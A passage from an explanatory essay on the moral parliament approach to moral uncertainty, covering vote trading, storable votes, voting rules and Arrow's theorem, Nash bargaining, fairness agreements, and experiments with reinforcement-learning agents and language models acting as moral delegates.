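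Casella and Macé conclude that neither trading votes for votes nor selling them for money reliably raises welfare under majority rule. Gains require restrictive assumptions. One of the more favourable findings they report comes from Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros, who studied a system similar to the imagined lottery. The outcome moves in proportion to each side's share of the vote, so every vote counts and there is no threshold to reach. When voters were uncertain of one another's preferences and nobody had reason to expect to be on the losing side, trading left every voter at least as well off, on average, as a ban would have. A laboratory test broadly confirmed this, although some participants lost in the long run.

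The comparison with the parliament is loose, because Xefteris and Ziros's voters bought votes with money, on a single issue. When those voters knew one another's preferences, trading could make them worse off overall. Moral delegates would usually know what the other theories recommend, so this less favourable result may be closer to their situation.

### How people trade in the laboratory

Nobody has run the moral parliament as an experiment, but recent work tests whether people make harmful trades when they can. In *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* (2024, final version 2025), Charroin and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity rule.

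A computer simulation generated 10,000 random sets of preferences for each combination of three or five voters and between three and 18 projects. If everyone votes sincerely, majority rule produces twice the average payoff of unanimity with three voters, and six times with five. The simulated voters instead took whichever deal gave them the largest immediate gain, ignoring everyone else. Once there were enough projects, unanimity did better than majority rule. More projects mean more opportunities for deals, and under majority rule two voters can make a deal that harms a third, who could veto it under unanimity.

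Charroin and Vanberg then put real people in groups of three, with three projects to vote on. The participants made many, but not all, of the deals the simulation predicted. They were less likely to make a deal if it lowered the group's total payoff or was complicated and involved all three voters or all three projects. Under majority rule, trading sometimes harmed individuals but more often led to the outcome with the highest total payoff.

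The researchers suggest that the participants were reluctant to hurt others and had trouble finding complex deals. Moral delegates may not share these limits, since a delegate has no reason to spare the other theories and we can imagine her to be as clever as we like. She might therefore behave more like the simulation than like the participants.

### Saving votes instead of trading them

A minority can also concentrate its influence without finding a trading partner. In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed letting committee members save their votes for later meetings. In other versions, each voter has one regular vote on every issue and some bonus votes to add wherever she likes. Voters don't have to trust each other to keep a deal, because each one only decides how to distribute her own votes across issues.

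The minority wins when it cares a great deal about an issue and the majority cares little, which is when its victory does the most good overall. In the dispute between Groups A and B, B's members could concentrate their votes on the third proposal, which matters three times as much to them as to A's members. When Casella, Palfrey and Riezman tested the system in the laboratory, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted, with little or no loss to the group as a whole.

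The ideal strategy is hard to calculate because it depends on what everyone else does. The difficulty mattered surprisingly little in an earlier experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003). Participants did not use the ideal strategy, but they cast more votes on issues they cared more about, which was enough to bring the groups' results very close to the theoretical prediction.

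Two studies used preferences from outside the laboratory:

- Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used responses from voters in student elections to simulate the results with and without a single bonus vote. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it won at least one contest with a probability of 15–30%. When it did win, total welfare rose with a probability of 85–95%.
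- Casella and Luis Sanchez surveyed about 600 Californians on four propositions intended for the state's 2016 ballot. The participants divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was to them. Some then voted with one bonus vote, and others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which concentrating votes on one issue costs more and more. The researchers drew on the answers to simulate 10,000 elections under each system. The minority won at least one proposition in 30–40% of them.

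Casella and Macé report that, in the Californian study, the two systems achieved between 80% and 99% of the welfare gain that perfect decisions would have produced over random choice, compared with between 72% and 95% for majority rule. Storing votes gave minorities some victories and modestly improved the overall result.

A very small bloc would gain less. Suppose each delegate in the two-issue example gets two votes to distribute as she likes, so H has 20 votes and M has 180. If M puts 90 on each issue, H cannot win either one. With ten issues and ten votes per delegate, H has 100 votes. If it put them all on human safety, it would beat the 90 that M would have there if M spread its votes evenly. With a weight of one in a million, H would need a million issues to do the same.

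Even then, M might guess what H was planning and defend that issue. Casella, Laslier and Macé, in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, compare this contest to hide-and-seek, in which the minority tries to concentrate its votes where the majority has not. H would struggle to hide its plan, since everyone knows that it cares about human safety. It would have to rely on M thinking the issue too unimportant to defend.

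### Fairness agreements

At least one large philanthropic funder has tried to apply this sort of reasoning to real money. In January 2018 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy published *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, which describes how the funder might divide its capital among worldviews, meaning debatable sets of beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview gives most weight to the long-term future, another focuses on people alive in the near term, and a third considers both people and animals in the near term.

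Karnofsky did not want to score every grant on one scale, because the funder would probably end up putting nearly everything behind a single worldview. He illustrated the problem with a choice between campaigns to free hens from cages and charities that help people in poverty. Suppose the campaigns improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, the charities improve one year of human life for every $500, and a chicken-year counts for 0.5% of a human one. The campaigns are then 2,500 times as cost-effective. Then a rare chance arises to improve two million years of human life for $1 million. It is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the poverty charities but less than half as cost-effective as the campaigns, so a funder using a single scale would reject it. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway, since it would take only $1 million of a $100 million budget.

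As in the two-issue example, one side gives up something ordinary so that the other can have something exceptional. Karnofsky suggested treating worldviews as agents who could make deals of this kind. For instance, the long-term and near-term worldviews might agree that the long-term one gets extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years turns out to be above some level, and the near-term one gets extra if the risk is below some other level.

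An example with invented numbers shows why both might agree. Suppose high and low risk are equally likely, and the long-term worldview values a dollar ten times as much when risk is high as when it is low. The near-term worldview values a dollar the same either way. The near-term worldview offers to hand over $20 million if risk is high, in return for $30 million if risk is low, which gives it an average gain of $5 million. The long-term worldview gains the equivalent of $200 million if risk is high and loses $30 million if it is low, an average gain of $85 million.

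By the time the funder considered such a deal, it knew something about the risks. Karnofsky's answer was a "fairness agreement", in which the funder honours a deal that the worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less. If the risks look larger than anyone would have expected before studying them, the long-term worldview gets more money.

But this past deal is imaginary, so someone has to decide how much the worldviews knew when they made it, what they expected and how hard each one bargained. A person who already favours one worldview could easily imagine terms that suit it. Karnofsky wrote that the funder felt "quite unsettled" about how to identify these agreements in practice. He expected to recommend more than half of the capital for the long-term future and about 10% for straightforward charity, but he reached these figures by judgement, not by calculating them from a bargain.

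Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that it still had work to do on dividing money among worldviews. In a newsletter from late 2025, staff member Jeremy Klemin listed worldview diversification among the concepts essential to the funder's grantmaking.

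## How the voting rule decides what a small bloc gets

In the two-issue example, M's delegates conceded human safety because they believed they might lose the issue they cared about most in a lottery. They have less reason to fear this under other voting rules. The table compares the rules using the same 10 and 90 delegates and the same stakes.

| Rule | Who wins human safety | H's score | M's score |
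|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority on each issue | M | 0 | 101 |
| Real lottery, no trade | H, with a 10% chance | 10.1 expected | 90.9 expected |
| Real lottery, with a trade | H | 100 | 100 |
| Imagined lottery, no trade | M | 0 | 101 |
| Imagined lottery, with a trade | H | 100 | 100 |
| Largest party decides everything | M | 0 | 101 |
| Approval voting, strict standard | M | 0 | 101 |
| Approval voting, lenient standard | H | 100 | 100 |
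| Weighted scoring on a common scale | H | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted scoring, each issue rescaled from 0 to 1 | M | 0 | 101 |
| Borda scores | M | 0 | 101 |

M wins everything else under all of these rules except the real lottery without a trade, which gives H a 10% chance on that issue too.

Under simple majority voting, M wins both issues without H's votes, so H has nothing to sell.

A small bloc does much better under majority rule when no bloc has a majority. Suppose M splits into two blocs of 45 that both still mildly oppose H on human safety but disagree about everything else. H's ten votes now decide the main issue. Either larger bloc would gain by voting with H on human safety in return for H's votes on the main issue, since that bloc and H would together have 55 votes on each. The lottery therefore matters most to a small bloc that faces a single majority.

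### The rival rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord point out that the rival rules for moral uncertainty can all be described as parliaments with different procedures. Following your favourite theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power, even if it has no majority. If every other party has ten delegates or fewer, 11 out of 100 are enough. The problem of how to count theories then becomes one of deciding which delegates belong to the same party.

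Choosing the option most likely to be permissible corresponds to approval voting, in which each delegate approves as many options as she likes and the option with the most approvals wins. The delegates may not vote tactically or make deals. In the two-issue example, they choose among four packages, one for each way of dividing the issues between the blocs. If delegates approve only their best package, the one that gives M both issues wins by 90 approvals to 10. If they approve any package worth at least 90 points to them, all 100 approve the one that gives human safety to H and everything else to M, while only 90 approve the one that gives M both. So whether H gets human safety depends on how strictly the delegates interpret "permissible", the same ambiguity that changed the verdict about eating meat.

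Maximising expected choiceworthiness corresponds to range voting. Each delegate gives every option a score, and the highest total wins, again with no tactics or deals. On human safety, H's delegates contribute 10 × 100 = 1,000 points and M's contribute 90 × 1 = 90, so H wins without trading. But if the rule makes every delegate give 1 to the option she prefers on each issue and 0 to the other, M wins by 90 points to 10, and range voting becomes majority voting.

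Scoring on a common scale lets a small bloc win whenever its stake is high enough, but the parliament does not. Suppose M's stake in human safety is 50 instead of 1. Its delegates then contribute 4,500 points and H loses, but H would win again if its own stake were 1,000 instead of 100. Under the parliament's imagined lottery, H loses when M's stake is 50, however much H cares. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists sensitivity to the strong opinions of small groups as a drawback of weighted sums, because it leads to fanaticism.

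However, a minor value whose stakes are small on the common scale may do better by bargaining than by having its preferences added up. Suppose H values human safety at only 5 points and everything else at 0.05. When preferences are added up, H's 50 points on human safety lose to M's 90. In the parliament, H still cares a hundred times as much about human safety as about the other issue, and M still has little to lose by conceding, so the trade goes through.

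A compromise between the two approaches is to rescale each delegate's scores so that her best package is worth 1 and her worst is worth 0. H's stake in human safety then counts for 100/101 of a point per delegate, and would stay just under 1 even if H cared a billion times as much. In the original example, H wins by about 9.9 points to 0.9. With stakes this lopsided, H wins whenever human safety makes up less than about a ninth of M's total stakes, which is close to the condition for a full vote trade.

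Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if every rule can be redescribed as a parliament, the parliament may seem to add little. They still think the redescription is useful because it lets philosophers apply results from the study of voting. They leave open exactly which parliaments are equivalent to which rules.

### When theories only rank the options

Scoring requires each theory to specify how much better one option is than another. For theories that only rank options, William MacAskill proposed using Borda scores. In the simplest version, each delegate gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins.

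In Kira's parliament, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. The linguine gets 130 or 140 points, depending on how the ten delegates for all animals rank their two worst dishes. The pie gets 80 or 90 and the curry gets 80. The linguine wins because the 40 human-welfare delegates rank it second.

Borda scoring helps options that many delegates rank fairly high, but it ignores how strongly a delegate prefers one option to the next. In the two-issue example, M's 90 delegates rank the clean sweep first, at 101 points, and conceding human safety second, at 100. H's 10 delegates rank that concession second and the clean sweep last. The clean sweep gets 90 × 3 = 270 Borda points, while the concession gets 100 × 2 = 200. H would need more than a third of the delegates for the concession to outscore the clean sweep.

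Adding options that nobody wants can also reverse the result. Suppose somebody proposes eight near-copies of the package in which each bloc wins only the issue it cares less about. Both blocs rank all of these below the concession. M's delegates still place the concession one step below the clean sweep, but H's delegates now place it ten steps above. The concession gets 1,000 points and the clean sweep 990, so H wins on human safety. MacAskill and colleagues try to avoid such results by weighting options according to how much of the space of possibilities they cover, so that near-copies share the weight of one option. This method requires choosing a way to measure that space.

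### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid all such problems. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, set out his conditions for theories choosing among actions:

- If every theory prefers A to B, the rule should not choose B.
- If the rule chooses A over B, adding a further option should not make it choose B.
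- No single theory, fixed in advance, should decide every outcome.

With three or more options, no deterministic rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings.

The difficulty arises because removing an option that the rule did not pick can change which of the others wins. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the rule picks A and B is then removed, a majority vote between A and C picks C, because two of the three theories prefer C to A. The same happens if the rule picks B and C is removed, or if it picks C and A is removed.

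Following a fixed favourite theory violates the third condition, and Borda scores violate the second. The theorem does not apply to scoring on a common scale, because that uses more information than rankings contain. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the extra information has to include comparisons between theories. Measuring the strength of each theory's preferences in its own units is not enough. The parliament avoids comparisons between theories, so it has to violate one of the theorem's conditions.

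Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* disagreed about what to give up. One wanted to drop the second condition and doubted that it was desirable. Another replied that the parliament needs at least a weaker form of it, so that adding a near-copy of an existing option cannot change the result.

### Ten similar options and a terrible one

Nearly identical options cause trouble for the imagined lottery too. A commenter named Harras raised the problem with Bostrom. Suppose 90% of the delegates are split equally among ten options that differ very little, and the remaining 10% favour option X, which all the others consider terrible. If every delegate votes for her favourite, X wins with 10% of the vote against 9% for each of the other options, although the person is 90% sure that X is terrible.

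If delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, two of the ten groups could easily prevent this by uniting behind one option and beating X by 18 votes to 10. But the delegates believe a lottery picks the winner. They think X has a 10% chance however the other 90 votes are divided, so they have no reason to unite. Telling them the truth would solve this problem, but it would also remove a majority's reason to bargain.

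Bargaining can partly solve this problem. The 90 delegates want to reduce X's chance of winning, so they have a reason to offer its supporters concessions on other motions. They need to win over only one of X's ten supporters. If that delegate switches to one of the similar options, that option gets 10 votes and X gets 9. Bargaining doesn't help when there is only one motion, or when X's supporters care about nothing else.

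In the LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested allowing only votes between two options. X would then lose to any of the others by 90 votes to 10. But the order of the votes can decide the result. With the three theories above, A beats B and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Someone therefore has to set the order of the votes, and Bostrom had not specified how. The participant's alternative was approval voting, which would also defeat X but requires a standard for what delegates should approve.

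Another suggestion was to hold elimination rounds, removing the least popular option each time. As the similar options dropped out, their supporters would move to those that remained, and X would eventually lose. To keep the lottery's incentives, the delegates would have to believe in each round that it was the only vote on the issue, so they would need to forget the earlier rounds.

The participant who suggested this was unsure whether the delegates should still remember their agreements. If they forgot, a bloc could trade the same votes twice. If they remembered, they might work out that there had been earlier rounds. Elimination also works against compromises, because an option that everybody ranks second has no first-choice votes and goes out in the first round unless delegates have already agreed to support it.

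### Agents trained to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman built an early system in which moral theories vote. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and tested the system on versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit some number of people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. In their setup, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a duty-based theory counts only those harmed by the agent's own action.

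Ecoffet and Lehman compared two voting schemes. In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and learns during training to spend it to its own advantage. The system multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory, takes the action with the highest total and deducts what each theory spent. In variance voting, the system sets the votes itself. It scores each action according to each theory, rescales the scores so that every theory's scores vary equally on average across the situations the agent meets, and adds them up, weighted by credence.

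Under Nash voting with a single trolley, the theory with more credence always won, even when the number of people in danger was very large. Both theories used all their votes on their preferred action because they had no later decision to save for. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, and did not know at the first how many people the second would threaten, the theories saved votes when the stakes were low, much as people do with storable votes. This fits the earlier finding that a small bloc needs a second issue before it can turn strong feeling into influence. Under variance voting, the number of people in danger mattered even with one trolley, so a theory with low credence could win if enough was at stake for it.

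In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Pushing the man was best under utilitarianism, doing nothing was best under the duty-based theory, and diverting the trolley was tolerable under both. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted it unless the researchers had trained the theories without information about which opponent they would face. Under variance voting, the agent chose the compromise when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

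Variance voting had a different weakness. When the researchers added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the agent's choice changed in many cases from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though neither theory ever favoured doomsday. Doomsday scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the duty-based theory, so rescaling shrank utilitarianism's other preferences much more.

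In a simplified case where the agent makes one decision and the trolley always threatens ten people, utilitarianism needs just over 50% credence to win without the doomsday option, and about 77% with it. Nash voting did not have this problem, but its training was often unstable.

The theories in these experiments competed and could not make binding agreements, so their failure to compromise under Nash voting is not evidence against a parliament whose delegates can make such agreements. The experiments do show how much depends on the bargaining stage. When budgets were proportional to credence and there were no deals, the less probable theory lost every one-off decision, and its savings helped only when it had another decision to spend them on.

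### Language models as delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, proposed a parliament of language models, with delegations for utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. One model in each delegation writes an answer to a moral question. Models from the other delegations then revise it in turn, aiming to bring it closer to their own theories while keeping it acceptable to the rest. An evaluator for each theory scores every revised answer from 0 to 1, and the system picks the answer with the highest total after weighting each score by the credence in that theory.

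The proposal describes delegates who believe in proportional chances voting, but this last step uses range voting. A theory with 1% of the weight can therefore change an answer's total by at most 0.01, so it can decide the result only when the other theories are almost indifferent. Any larger influence would have to come from the revisions.

The project reported that its design reduced errors by 57.3% compared with a baseline, but that figure comes from a test of the evaluators alone. The researchers gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, each with human scores for the three theories. The chatbots then scored 20 new answers, and the researchers measured the error by adding up the squared differences between the chatbots' scores and the human ones. In the baseline, the same chatbots saw no examples and gave each answer one overall moral score, which the researchers compared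 with all three human scores. The total error fell by 35.2% for Claude, 72.3% for Bard and 64.3% for ChatGPT, an average of 57.3%.

Much of this improvement was built into the comparison. One example answer, which approved of stealing food when starving, had human scores of 0 for duty-based ethics, 0.8 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for virtue ethics. No single number can match all three, and even the best choice, 0.4, leaves an error of 0.32. Ouwerx and colleagues showed that chatbots given examples can roughly imitate people's judgements of what each theory would approve. They did not test negotiation, voting or what happens to a theory with little weight.

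*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives a reason to test the discussion stage separately. In its experiments, copies of the same language model discussed moral dilemmas. After six rounds, the groups were more willing than a single copy to approve of harming a minority for greater overall welfare. The copies did not represent different theories, so they were not a moral parliament. But if delegates built from language models shift in the same way, discussion could give utilitarianism more influence than its share of the delegates, under any voting rule.

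### Parliaments that divide money

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool shows more clearly how much the rule matters, because it can apply several rules to the same delegates. In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities based a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The delegates, about two thirds of whom held some form of utilitarianism, divided money among nine imaginary projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

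The favourite-theory rule, which follows the most popular worldview, sent the money to preventing catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp welfare and AI risk, where the stakes are enormous according to some worldviews. Ranked choice voting, which eliminates the least popular project in each round, favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money more widely, and bargaining and a "moral marketplace" spread it most widely. In the marketplace, each worldview spends a share of the budget equal to its share of the delegates, so a worldview with 3% of the delegates always has 3% of the money to spend, whereas it has none under the favourite-theory rule.

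The voting methods disagreed in similar ways in a healthcare version of the tool. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues gave six worldviews equal numbers of delegates and had them consider five ways to fight COVID-19. Borda scores selected a campaign to encourage vaccination, because every worldview ranked it fairly high. Expected choiceworthiness put everything into research on a new vaccine, because two of the six worldviews favoured it very strongly. When those two were given additional delegates, nearly every method favoured vaccine research. The results of the bargaining methods changed least, because the minorities still controlled part of the budget.

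The rule matters even more to a minority with extreme preferences. The charity evaluator GiveWell commissioned a survey of people similar to those its recommended programmes serve. Some respondents would put saving a life above any increase in incomes, however large. Rethink Priorities notes that such people would have very little influence if an evaluator took the median answer. They could have much more under expected choiceworthiness, approval voting or maximin, which chooses whatever is best for the least satisfied worldview.

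These results are more encouraging for minor values than the two-issue example, partly because money is easy to divide. A worldview with 1% of a budget can pay for something without persuading anyone. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, a bloc with 1% of the votes can gain nothing from them unless another bloc wants them.

### Whether the model can be fully specified

Newberry and Ord concede that a complete specification of the moral parliament may be as hard to find as the ideal form of government. This concession is therefore serious. Expected choiceworthiness takes its structure from the standard theory of decisions under factual uncertainty, which most decision theorists accept, but political theory has no equally accepted model of a parliament. Newberry and Ord see this as a considerable challenge, but not a decisive objection.

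They have some grounds for that. An imaginary parliament is easier to design than a real one, since its designer can decide what the delegates believe and doesn't have to persuade anyone to obey the result. The rival rules are incomplete too, because the favourite-theory rule needs a way of counting theories and expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale. The choice of rule also often makes no difference. In the two-issue example, M almost always wins the issue it cares about most.

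The rules give different results on human safety, though, and a minor value's influence depends on issues like that one. Bostrom's prediction that a weak theory can win what it cares about most holds under some defensible rules and fails under others, so a parliament's designer could choose the rule that gives the answer they already wanted.

Rethink Priorities (2026) has tried not to rely on a single rule. In May 2026 it launched a fund that divides real donations among charitable funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Its model calculates an allocation under each of nine methods, then averages the results, weighted by the credence given to each method. This gives small worldviews some protection. If a method with 20% credence gives a project 10% of the budget, the project gets at least 2%, even if the other eight methods give it nothing.

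But somebody still has to choose the methods and their credences. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities wrote in the discussion of the launch that he chose the methods. Averaging is itself a rule, and it suits budgets better than decisions that cannot be divided. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking people which methods they find fairest and which results they find most acceptable. Such a survey could give the choice of rule some legitimacy when a public body divides a health budget.

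A person seeking moral advice from the parliament can choose a voting rule and defend the choice. That would not help someone using the parliament to predict how a mind with several values will act, because the prediction is only as reliable as the evidence that the mind resolves conflicts between its values in the way the rule assumes.

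## Replacing the vote with a bargain, and how many decisions it covers

You can avoid choosing a voting rule by having the delegates only bargain, then doing whatever they agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out this version of the parliament, using a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The results depend heavily on how many decisions the delegates settle at once.

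### The weighted Nash bargain

Nash began with four conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No available alternative should be better for one party and at least as good for the others. Changing the unit in which a party measures its gains should not affect the agreement, and neither should removing an option the parties would not have chosen. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. This rule favours equal division. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a deal that gives two parties 4 points each has a product of 16, and so beats one that gives them 2 and 6, with a product of 12.

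Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need a version for theories with unequal credences. For two theories, you choose the option A that maximises

(T1's score for A − d1)^p1 × (T2's score for A − d2)^p2

Here p1 and p2 are your credences in the two theories, and d1 and d2 are the theories' scores for the disagreement point, the outcome without a bargain. Each bracket is therefore a theory's gain from the bargain, and neither gain may be negative. The options include lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one act and a 70% chance of another.

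The formula works without putting the theories' scores on a common scale. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the best option stays the best. How you count theories also doesn't matter, because if you split one into ten identical copies, their exponents add up to the original exponent.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the rule with three options. A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B scores 0.7 on both, and C scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The disagreement point is 0 for each theory. With evenly split credence, B has a product of 0.7, while a coin flip between A and C has a product of 0.5. B beats every other option and every lottery when credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

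You can find the upper limit by moving a little probability from B to A. For each unit of probability moved, the first theory gains 0.3 and the second loses 0.7. Both theories start at 0.7, so as a fraction of the starting value, the gain is 3/7 and the loss is 1. The move raises the weighted product only if p1 × 3/7 is greater than 1 − p1, that is, if p1 is above 0.7.

Averaging the same scores also selects B when credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the bargain is no better at finding this compromise. The two rules differ outside that range. At 90% credence in the first theory, averaging selects A, while the bargain gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B, so the less probable theory keeps some influence.

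### What happens without a deal

When two people can't agree on a price, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the goods. That is their disagreement point. When two theories in one mind can't agree, nothing so definite follows, because you still have to act. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- Each theory gets its worst available score.
- A lottery picks one theory, with a probability equal to its credence, and that theory decides.
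- You do nothing, or whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* had other intuitions. One found the lottery fairly natural. Another suggested a typical person's life, which includes kindness to family, some charitable giving, white lies, a little cheating on taxes and no murder.

The outcome depends heavily on the choice of disagreement point. Suppose that in the two-issue example M's stake in human safety is 50 instead of 1. If the disagreement point is each bloc's worst package, the weighted bargain gives H a 30% chance of winning human safety, the most it could have obtained with its votes. If the disagreement point is the lottery without a deal, H's chance is only about 12%. M already expects 135 of its possible 150 points from that lottery, so it has little to gain from an agreement and can hold out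 for better terms.

With M's original stake of 1, H is certain to win human safety from either disagreement point. When the disagreement point is the worst package, this requires the ratio of M's stakes, *c*/*B*, to be below *w*/(1 − *w*), the same condition as for a full vote trade. The result about small blocs therefore does not depend on voting.

Hopeless options can also affect the outcome through the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals count morally. Suppose he splits his credence evenly between their counting and their not counting.

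| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

Without the migraine project, the worst scores on the two theories are 10 and 0. Eradication beats these by 5 and 9 points, giving a product of 45, while cash and leaflets each have a product of 0. Adding the migraine project changes the worst scores to −50 and 0. Cash then has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication has 65 × 9 = 585, so Abdullah should switch to cash, even though the migraine project is no better than cash on either theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring such options when finding the worst scores, which prevents the switch.

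A bad disagreement point can even lead to fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 99% credence would lose 1 point by conceding a decision and another 1,000 if the talks failed, while for a theory with 1% credence, failure is no worse than losing the decision. The formula then gives the decision to the 1% theory. The bargain resists fanaticism only if the disagreement point does not put the more probable theory in such a weak position.

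### Jenny's two choices

The number of decisions the bargain covers matters at least as much. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main example is Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. Under common-sense morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

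| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose Jenny takes the choices separately, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point. If she funds the extinction work with probability *q*, utilitarianism gains 19*q* and common-sense morality gains 1 − *q*. Their product is largest when *q* is one half, so under the formula she flips a coin. The result would be the same if utilitarianism had 19 million points at stake, because multiplying every product by a constant does not change which is largest. She also flips a coin over whether to kill. If her credences were unequal, the probability that each choice went a theory's way would equal her credence in that theory.

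Now suppose she decides both issues together. Excluding packages that both theories reject, the worst score on either theory is −10. Letting two die and funding the extinction work scores 19 points above that on each theory, for a product of 361. Two coin flips average 0 on each theory, a gain of 10 points and a product of 100. The formula therefore selects the first plan, which follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory.

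Bundling matters even more when the credences are unequal. With these stakes, Jenny should choose the same package until her credence in one of the theories exceeds 95%. A theory with 6% credence would therefore be certain to win its main issue if she bundled the choices, but would have only a 6% chance if she made them separately.

A single decision allows a deal only if one of the options is a good enough compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. You can block either shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, or block neither, which saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. A canary counts as much as a giraffe on Peter Singer's view and, let's suppose, a quarter as much on Shelly Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft then scores 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8,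 which leads to the same choice). A coin flip between the shafts averages 15 and 7.5, so with evenly split credence both sides agree to block neither.

But if Kagan's view had only 10% credence, Singer's side would expect 19 points from a lottery weighted by credence and would refuse the 18 points from blocking neither shaft. Both sides would accept this compromise only if each view had more than 20% credence. A view with very low credence usually still needs a second issue to bargain over.

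### Bargaining before the decision arrives

This explains why the single-decision case in the LessWrong discussion was so hard. In that case, A was vastly worse than B according to the slightly less probable theory. The Nash formula does not solve the problem, because if that theory has 49% credence and the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, B gets a 49% chance no matter how bad A is under that theory.

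The participant who raised the case did not want to rule it out by fiat, because someone on their deathbed might have only one important decision left. Another, who admitted the idea was ugly, suggested adding dummy motions that the delegates would believe were real but nobody would carry out, so that the minority could offer its votes on those. A third proposal had the delegates bargain behind a veil of ignorance, before learning which decisions they would face. The theory that considers A terrible could then give way in other possible cases in return for B in this one.

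Owen Cotton-Barratt worked through a small example of this kind in the same discussion. In it, you face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, each with probability one half. The table shows how much each theory gains or loses if you choose A instead of B, or C instead of D.

| | Theory I | Theory II |
|---|---|---|
| A instead of B | 2 | −1 |
| C instead of D | 1 | −2 |

He wanted to know whether bargaining was just weighted scoring in another form. The theories are mirror images, so any impartial way of rescaling their scores must treat them alike. When you weight the scores by credence and add them up, A beats B if Theory I has more than one third of your credence. C beats D if Theory I has more than two thirds, and ties with D at exactly two thirds.

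For the bargain, Cotton-Barratt took the lottery without a deal as the disagreement point and gave the theories equal exponents. Measure each theory's score from its worst result. With two thirds of the credence, Theory I expects 1 point without a deal, and Theory II expects 0.5. If they agree on A for certain and on C with probability *y*, Theory I expects 1 + *y*/2 and Theory II expects 1 − *y*. The product of their gains is

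*y*/2 × (1/2 − *y*)

This is largest when *y* is one quarter, so the bargain favours D where scoring is indifferent.

The difference is clearer if Theory I has 70% of the credence. Scoring then selects C for certain, while the same bargain gives C only about a 33% chance. Making the exponents proportional to credence raises this to about 42%, but D remains more likely. Another comment in the discussion points out that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that some set of weights would reproduce the bargain after the fact. Those weights would have to vary with the credences and with the other preferences in the parliament, so no fixed method of scoring would reproduce it.

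Bargaining in advance helps the smaller theory on the issue it cares about most. If you knew from the start that you faced C or D, Theory II, with 30% credence, would get D with a probability of 30%. When the theories bargain before you know which choice you will face, Theory II roughly doubles that chance by giving up B entirely.

But somebody has to specify which other decisions might have come up and how likely each was. In a deathbed decision, the more probable theory would take a real loss in return for concessions in decisions that never came up. Holden Karnofsky's fairness agreements have the same problem, since they also require honouring deals that nobody made.

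### A bet on the size of the universe

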